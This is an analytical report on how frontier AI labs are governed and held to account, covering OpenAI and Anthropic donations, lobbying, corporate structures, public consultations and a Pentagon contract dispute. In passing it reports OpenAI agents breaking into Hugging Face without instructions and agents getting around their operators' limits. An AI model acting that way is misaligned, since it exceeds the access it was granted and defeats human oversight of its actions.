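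Helen Toner reached a similar conclusion from inside a lab. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and left after its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that she and Tasha McCauley, another former director, later wrote that self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice" even with every advantage. In 2026, she thinks no plan should rest on trusting one person. This is a good test because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Altman or Amodei is trustworthy. It also counts against nationalising the labs under a president whom nobody else could restrain.

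### Donations and lobbying

The labs and their leaders also spend money to influence who makes the rules. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs that planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI, according to Fortune (2025). Some months later two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival group, Public First, to push for stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

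Gizmodo and Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, use federal records to list the main donations to Leading the Future. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) does the same for Amodei's donation. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describe what the companies themselves have given.

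| Donor | Amount | When | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 2025 | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | $50 million | By October 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | $20 million | February 2026 | Public First Action, for public education and policy work |
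| Anthropic | $20 million | July 2026 | The same, on the same terms |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | May 2026 | Public First's super PAC |
| OpenAI | Nothing to super PACs or candidates | As of June 2026 | |

Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and an affiliated group has run ads supporting a national standard in place of state laws. In February, Anthropic wrote that Public First Action would work for more transparency, controls on chip exports and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It said the group would also oppose any federal law that overrode state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. By July, Anthropic (2026) also wanted civil penalties, along with the outside testing and blocking powers that Amodei had called for in June. Both sides say they accept a federal law, so they disagree mainly about how strict it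 should be and what should happen to state laws.

OpenAI says that Brockman gave the money in a personal capacity and that no outside group speaks for the company. The distinction is legally real, but Brockman found it hard to maintain. He complained in an internal message that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" (Common Dreams, *Stand With the People*), and he dropped plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI's June agenda is close to Leading the Future's position on state laws, though OpenAI also asks for compulsory testing.

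Anthropic barred its first $20 million in donations from being spent on election campaigns. Many newspapers reported that the money would pay for campaigns, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked about a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging voters to call him about AI safeguards. Gottheimer sits on a five-member commission that the Democratic leader in the House set up to work on AI.

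NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These figures are weak evidence of what the money achieved. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races backed losers. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

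The two networks spent much more on party primaries, including $21.3 million on a single one in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future opposed him and he lost, although Public First spent more. Politicians elsewhere could reasonably conclude that writing such a law is politically risky. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won his race in California with Public First's help. The networks may also spend money in safe seats to earn the goodwill of people who will be writing laws regardless.

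Direct lobbying costs far less. Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI spent $3.75 million between January and September 2026. These totals combine the half-year figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* with the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI lobbied on subjects including security evaluations and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. The labs would need some such protection to agree on a slower pace of development, but it would also benefit companies that wanted to fix prices.

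The AI executives who met Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, cited by Common Dreams. At that meeting they signed the White House accord, which leaves the industry to police itself. The donations don't prove that Trump would otherwise have insisted on a binding law, since he had his own reasons to oppose one, but people who must live with the accord have good reason to wonder. A defender of the labs can say that lobbying is legal, that both sides do it, and that the sums are modest next to the $166 million the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent on the midterms or the more than $445 million Elon Musk spent. But Musk controls xAI, so he is not an outsider to the industry, although he has many other interests and not all of his spending should count as AI money.

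### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small one can't, so it may benefit from a rule even though complying costs it money.

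Critics accuse Anthropic in particular of supporting regulation out of self-interest. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors", James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic denies this and says good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. A lab can have selfish reasons to support a rule or to oppose one, so asking whom each proposal would burden is more useful than asking about the lab's motives.

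Anthropic has the stronger argument on transparency. It wants the duties to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would exempt a small company building a medical chatbot. They would still apply to a newcomer to the frontier, which might find them harder to afford than Anthropic does. The charge of self-interest is stronger against Anthropic's proposal that the government curb "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic presents this as a way to stop authoritarian states from catching up, and it may be right, but the curb would also protect its most valuable product from cheap copies. The public could benefit from both measures, but Anthropic shouldn't be the main judge of whether it does.

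Regulatory capture can also happen without lobbyists drafting rules. An opinion piece in ITWeb argues that companies can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention, whose expertise counts and which responses look feasible. An official who has learned about AI mostly from the labs may sincerely propose what the labs would have proposed. Well-staffed institutes such as AISI offer some protection, as long as they can examine models without relying on the developers' goodwill.

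### Responsible labs in an irresponsible race

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Coxon said that many of the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

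The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* summarises Coxon's view of his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many of OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that the company's founding argument kept them in the race. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not settle in its internal chat.

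Some of Coxon's former colleagues mostly accepted his account of the danger but disagreed about what to do. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog; paddo, 2026).

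A hypothetical example shows how sensible companies could get into this position. Suppose five labs each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and if any one of them quit, a sloppier newcomer would take its place and add two. Each lab can then truthfully say that it makes the world safer by staying, because the total risk is five points with it and six without it. Yet if all five stopped together and a law kept newcomers out, they would add no risk. Sharma and Monalisa describe the same trap, writing that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

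The labs reply that they want coordination because of this trap. Amodei published his plan for a slower pace four days after Coxon left, and Coxon is optimistic about agreements between American labs. But he doubts that these would prevent a global race, and thinks that preventing one may require measures with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Labs can't impose such a ban on a newcomer or a foreign rival. In the example, the risk reaches zero only because somebody has the power to keep everyone else out, which takes one or more governments.

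The example also depends on the assumption that the newcomer would be worse. Each lab assumes this about the others, and they can't all be right. A lab has strong financial reasons to overrate its own caution, and if it does, it will go on believing that its presence helps.

### Inevitability as a claim to authority

Labs often justify taking part in the race to superintelligence by saying that it is coming whatever they do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that this claim itself gives the labs authority. He calls the forecasts of AI leaders "politics masked as predictions" and writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". If people believe that a godlike machine is certain to arrive and might destroy everyone, he argues, they will want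 experts to guide them through it. The obvious experts are those building the machine, and public deliberation starts to seem dispensable.

The forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Investors fund superintelligence because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments hold back for fear of falling behind. Meanwhile, O'Sullivan says, politicians neglect people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is timed by software, or moderators who look at images of abuse to train a model to filter them. He would let workers help decide how software is used to manage them, and give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses such as facial recognition.

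Parts of the essay have dated badly. O'Sullivan treats dangerous AI as largely hypothetical and compares the theory of it to medieval theology. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. ITWeb's article offers a better version of the criticism for 2026. It argues that saying an AI system has "gone rogue" presents a failure of design or oversight as a story about a machine, and obscures the fact that people gave the system its permissions. This is a fair warning about language, but it applies less well to agents that found ways around their operators' limits, even though people chose to run those agents too.

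A more common reply to O'Sullivan is that the warnings also come from people with no AI products to sell. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Lovely introduces his interviews with several such people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. These people have reputations to defend, and some of them raise money for safety research, but they would gain little from making OpenAI's products sound powerful. Coxon also wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and that executives express milder fears in the press than in private.

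This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, and some evidence that it is justified. It doesn't support the labs' argument that superintelligence is inevitable, because many of these independent critics think people can still choose not to build it. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

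## Can a lab be made answerable to the public from within?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to restrain themselves without waiting for a law. They have chosen legal structures that require directors to consider more than profit, and they have asked thousands of people what they want from AI. Either method could make a lab more accountable, but only if it lets people other than the founders, investors and staff impose consequences when the lab goes wrong.

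### What a public benefit corporation owes, and who can sue it

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of an ordinary company run it for its shareholders. Those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

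Suppose Anthropic's directors learn that a new model could help criminals break into hospitals, and that holding it back for three months would cost $2 billion. An ordinary board could delay, since courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but it would have to defend the delay as good for the company in the long run. A public benefit board such as Anthropic's may delay simply because strangers would get hurt. But it may also release the model, because under the Delaware statute directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and didn't reach one that no person of sound judgement would approve. The legal form therefore does much more to protect directors who are careful than to restrain those who aren't.

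The hospitals could not enforce the public purpose, because the statute lets only shareholders sue to enforce it. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The Standard reported before Anthropic's listing that the company was expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. Going public therefore lowered the threshold to $2 million, which a charity or pension fund worried about safety could afford. But it would still have to persuade a court that the directors' decision was close to indefensible.

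Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls the shareholders' right to sue a hollow remedy, because the harms of AI fall mostly on people who own no shares. He adds that Delaware requires a report on the public benefit only every two years and lets the company keep it private. He would write measurable targets with deadlines into these companies' charters and require public annual reports, audited by independent experts. The targets would give a court something definite to enforce. But unlike the audited reports, they might draw effort away from risks that nobody had listed, as Amodei found with fixed safeguards.

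One of Marquis's examples was xAI, but CNBC reported a month later that xAI had dropped the status in 2024. A board and a majority of shareholders can normally drop it, so a public purpose may last only as long as the people in control want it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to solve this by giving another body power over the board.

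### Altman's removal and return

Before 2025, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial subsidiary and were, on paper, about as independent of financial interests as a board can be. They had a duty to the nonprofit's mission but none to maximise profit, and OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could dismiss them.

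On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026). Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever had voted for the removal and then regretted it.

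Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the board's motive for dismissing Altman. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but Toner's own account also focuses on honesty. She has said that Altman repeatedly withheld information and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors could dismiss him but often lacked the information they needed to supervise him.

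The episode also showed that a board's legal power over a company has little effect if the staff can leave and continue their work elsewhere. OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, and Microsoft could hire them and supply the computing power they needed. The staff were not neutral judges of the mission, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. A defender of the staff could reply that the directors had asked 770 people to accept a drastic decision with almost no explanation, and that some might have supported the board if it had explained itself. But few members of the public, whose interests the directors were supposed to protect, had any way to take part.

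Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli settlements, and several American states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth nearly $1 billion. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, calls the arrangement "ill-considered" because the board could harm Unilever as much as it liked and Unilever couldn't easily remove it. His objection applies to any body with a mission and no money at stake. It can ignore investors when they are wrong, but it can also ignore everyone else, and nothing in the structure ensures that the public shares its idea of the public good.

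### The attorneys general step in

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit keep a stake in the company but lose control of it. Former employees, charities and legal scholars objected. A nonprofit in the United States can't simply give away what it holds for a charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. OpenAI was registered in Delaware and based in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. After discussions with them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

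OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, a reorganisation of who owns and controls the company, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

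- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on it.
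- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition goes further than Delaware's statute. In the hospital example, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the risk of a break-in, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money. Two elected officials can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. OpenAI didn't appoint them and can't dismiss them, and in that respect they are the most substantial outside check on either company's structure.

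These checks are limited, though. When the recapitalisation took effect, the Foundation's board and the company's board had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Most of the company's supervisors were therefore supervising themselves, and two directors who sat only on the Foundation's board would still be a small minority. Each attorney general has thousands of other matters to handle, and neither office was set up to judge whether a frontier model is safe. Delaware also earns a large part of its revenue from the companies registered there, which gives it some reason not to alarm them. Only voters in two American states choose these officials, although most of ChatGPT's users live elsewhere.

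Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He sued in 2024, arguing among other things that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk was an awkward representative of the public because he owned a competitor that would have gained from a ruling against OpenAI. But ordinary members of the public generally can't sue over a charity's purpose, so such a case usually has to be brought by a donor, a director or an attorney general.

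### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a trust with five seats rather than a controlling charity. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. Lichtenberg lists the four in office in late October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic wants the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four is best known for it. Mowshowitz describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

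Bernanke was more answerable to the public as head of the Federal Reserve than he is as a trustee. The president nominated him to lead the Fed, the Senate approved him, and he then had to answer questions from Congress twice a year. Central bankers have a good deal of freedom from voters, but elected politicians choose them and can change the law that gives them their powers. He may be just as conscientious as a trustee, and he has no shares to bias his judgement, but the existing trustees voted him in, and no one outside the company had a say in that or can remove him.

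The trust's power comes from a single "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out from Anthropic's charter that the trust chose four of the seven directors, the common shareholders chose Dario and Daniela Amodei, and outside investors chose one. But one of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and in early October, shortly before the listing, the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive normally breaks a tie under the charter, so the trust had no working majority for about five months.

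If the trustees concluded that Anthropic was about to release a model it should hold back, they couldn't order a delay, because the trust doesn't set strategy or run operations, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Nor could they dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would vote to stop the release and, if necessary, dismiss him. This could work in a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it is much less useful when a release is a week away. The trust does get advance notice of some major decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. It may be able to act earlier in those cases.

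Shareholders can also change the trust. Anthropic said when it introduced the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish how large. loops found no such mechanism in the charter and reasoned that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Employees other than the founders have their own class of share, which carries votes on a few matters. These shares presumably also give them their part in the joint override that, on Mowshowitz's reading, the filing allows.

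If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's could vote with the founders to override the trustees. Some override is sensible, because five trustees who choose their own successors could become eccentric or incompetent, and giving them permanent control of one of the world's most valuable companies would be reckless. But the founders and employees run the company and own valuable stakes in it, so they are the people the trust is supposed to restrain. An override that needed approval from a court or public official would protect the company from bad trustees without letting insiders make the final decision.

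### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes control of the company more bluntly than its mission statements do, because a prospectus has to warn buyers about everything that might disappoint them. According to the prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, people who buy the ordinary "Class A" shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. The founders' 50.1% comes from one "Class F" share, which their company, Founder LLC, owns and which new shares can't dilute. It is enough to elect every director whom the trust doesn't choose.

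Dario Amodei is one of seven founders who each have one vote on how to use that share, and a majority normally decides. If they can't agree, the share's vote generally follows that of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the share loses its power 450 days later. Class A shareholders would then elect the minority of directors that the trust doesn't choose. But the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports, so shareholders could replace only some of their directors each year.

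Lichtenberg notes that founder control is common among technology companies, and that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's trust is more unusual, and it makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts Anthropic from having to use only independent directors on the committee that nominates board members and oversees its governance. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. Anthropic justifies the trust on the grounds that it is independent of management, but the trust has allowed the company to give a senior manager a formal governance role that most listed companies would have to reserve for outsiders.

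The filing also warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the warning that decisions made for the mission "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The warning is useful to the public because investors who have read it will find it harder to claim later that Anthropic promised to put returns first. Amazon and Google, which are large suppliers to Anthropic, get shares that generally carry no vote.

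Protection from shareholders has a drawback, because shareholders sometimes raise the public's concerns. The Straits Times recalls that activists tried for years to bring up children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, where Zuckerberg has most of the votes. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. A similar campaign could get a hearing at Anthropic's annual meeting, but the founders could defeat it with their single share. This structure would serve the public better than Meta's only if the founders were wiser than Zuckerberg.

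The table sets out who holds which powers in each company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the board? | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust elects a majority; the founders' 50.1% decides the rest |
| Who chooses the people who appoint it? | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees; the founders hold their share by right |
| Who can dismiss the directors? | The Foundation | The trust can remove its own; shareholders, led by the founders, can remove the others |
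| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The board, but not the trust directly |
| Who can overrule the body at the top? | A court, if an attorney general sues | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Who can enforce the public purpose? | The two attorneys general; shareholders with a large enough holding | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

Neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's gives a formal role to users or to people whom the models harm. OpenAI's has the stronger link to the public because two elected officials can enforce it. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from its board than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from OpenAI's board, but only insiders can choose or overrule the trustees.

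### Evaluators inside the labs

A trustee or attorney general can use a power only if she knows when to use it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. They could help, because someone working inside a company could see a training run in progress instead of testing a finished model for a few weeks.

Suppose an evaluator at one of the labs notices that engineers have switched off the monitoring on a powerful model to meet a deadline, and she has no authority to switch it back on. If her contract lets her report only to the managers who hired her, the public is still relying on those managers. If she can report to the trustees or to OpenAI's safety committee, she gives people with power the kind of information that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. If she can publish without the company's permission, journalists, customers and legislators can act on it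 too.

A lab has fair reasons to limit publication, since a report on a weakness in its security could help thieves steal the model. A short delay and the removal of dangerous details would address most of that risk, and METR and Redwood showed after the attack on Hugging Face that outsiders can publish a useful report on a sensitive incident. The evaluator's independence is harder to protect. A lab that admits her voluntarily can decline to renew her contract, and a research organisation whose work depends on access may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it. An audit required by law would continue even if the lab no longer wanted it.

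### Asking the public what a model should do

Evaluators can report whether a lab follows its rules, but they can't tell it what most people think the rules should be. Labs have used consultations to find that out since 2023.

Anthropic ran its first large experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis grouped people who voted alike, so the researchers could look for statements popular in every group. The researchers turned those statements into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

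The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. This was good evidence that a lab can use public input without making its product worse. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on disability rights that came from the experiment.

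The method also left out the hardest questions, where people most need a fair way to settle their disagreements. It kept statements the groups agreed on and set aside those that divided them. If half the participants had wanted a model to tell anyone how much of a medicine is fatal and half had wanted it to refuse, the public constitution would have contained no rule on the point, and the company would have decided.

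OpenAI paid others to design the process. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. It said at the start that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being. One of the winning teams, led by Andrew Konya, asked Americans to develop guidelines on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every group the researchers examined, including both political parties.

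That result weakens the excuse OpenAI's leaders gave in 2023, that they did not yet know how to let people decide democratically. A country's medical rules would need a more careful process than a two-week online exercise, and agreement among Americans doesn't bind anyone in India. But OpenAI could have afforded thousands of such exercises, and neither cost nor speed explains why it never let one decide anything.

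OpenAI's later work, called "collective alignment", was more closely tied to its product. In August 2025 it published a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged different answers to contentious questions. The researchers compared those judgements with what the Model Spec would require and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes to the text and postponed or declined others. The participants had a traceable effect on the rules, which is more than most consultations achieve, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements deserved a change. Microsoft also kept control of the final text when it consulted on its draft code of conduct.

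### What 52,000 answers can establish

Anthropic has since consulted far more people. Its *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026) announced the Anthropic Public Record, a survey whose first round asked 52,000 Americans about their biggest hopes and concerns. Anthropic had also used Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude asks the questions, to survey 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, and had held dozens of focus groups. The company invited anyone to send in hard questions about AI and promised to report publicly on what it does about them, including where it falls short.

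A sample of 52,000 is very precise if the researchers chose people at random. For a question that splits the public evenly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 52,000) ≈ 0.0043,

or about 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents it would be about 3.1 points. So if 60% of the larger sample named job losses as a concern, the true share of Americans would very probably lie between 59.6% and 60.4%.

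The formula accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the population, not for a sample that leaves out certain kinds of people. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how the company found its respondents. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postcards and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 46 of the 48 states. Its readers and the others it wrote to were not typical voters, and too few of Roosevelt's supporters replied. The 81,000 Claude users are a reasonable source on what users want, but treating them as the public raises a similar problem, because people who dislike AI enough to avoid it could not be among them.

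Even from a perfect sample, Anthropic would not learn the answers to questions it didn't ask. A person invited to list hopes and fears may write that she is afraid of losing her job, but she hasn't been asked whether Anthropic should train a stronger model next year, or whether somebody else should decide that. To its credit, the company put "Who decides the rules for AI?" at the top of its list of hard questions, so it knows that people want an answer. But it chose the survey's questions, it will interpret the replies, and it can ignore them. It would have been free to continue training even if 90% of respondents had asked it to stop.

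Anthropic's promise to report back covers one half of accountability, which is explaining its decisions. The promise would be more useful if Anthropic said before each round which decision the answers would inform and what result would change its mind. Readers could then compare the decision with that earlier statement instead of with a list of actions the company chose afterwards.

### What independent polls found

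Independent pollsters can ask whether people want these companies to be in charge, a question the labs' own surveys leave out. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, so distrust of the companies doesn't amount to support for government control. Later that year Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

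In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while a median of 37% trusted the United States to do so. Most leading labs answer mainly to American law, so many of their users depend on a regulator they trust less than their own.

These polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, the labs' pauses and Anthropic's listing, and opinion may have changed since. The exit poll at the American midterms shows no sign that opinion has become more favourable, though it measured attitudes to the technology, not to the companies' right to make decisions about it. People may also answer differently once they have to choose a particular regulator and accept its drawbacks.

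Still, the results bear on legitimacy in the descriptive sense, and the labs can't claim that kind of legitimacy from surveys that had no questions about it. The distrust of government is also a reason not to assume that the public would be content if a ministry took over the labs' decisions.

A lab could give its public consultations a role in its governance without waiting for legislation. Anthropic's trustees elect new trustees themselves, and they had an empty seat in October. They could invite a randomly selected panel of citizens to hear evidence and nominate someone for the seat, and promise to vote for that person. One trustee out of five would not control the company, and a panel from one country could not represent the world. But someone the founders and trustees had not chosen would have a vote on who sits on Anthropic's board.

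## Who decides when a lab and a government disagree?

In February 2026 the American defence department told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every defence contractor. By September the heads of several labs were asking the government for limits on AI, and the president declined to impose them.

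### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, few of which the two sides dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude or shut down a model it had already delivered.

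In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered in January that every contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst needs time to follow one person through those records, but a model could follow millions.

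Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The act lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

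That afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those most dependent on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have prevented a haulage firm that delivered food to army bases from using Claude for its payroll. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

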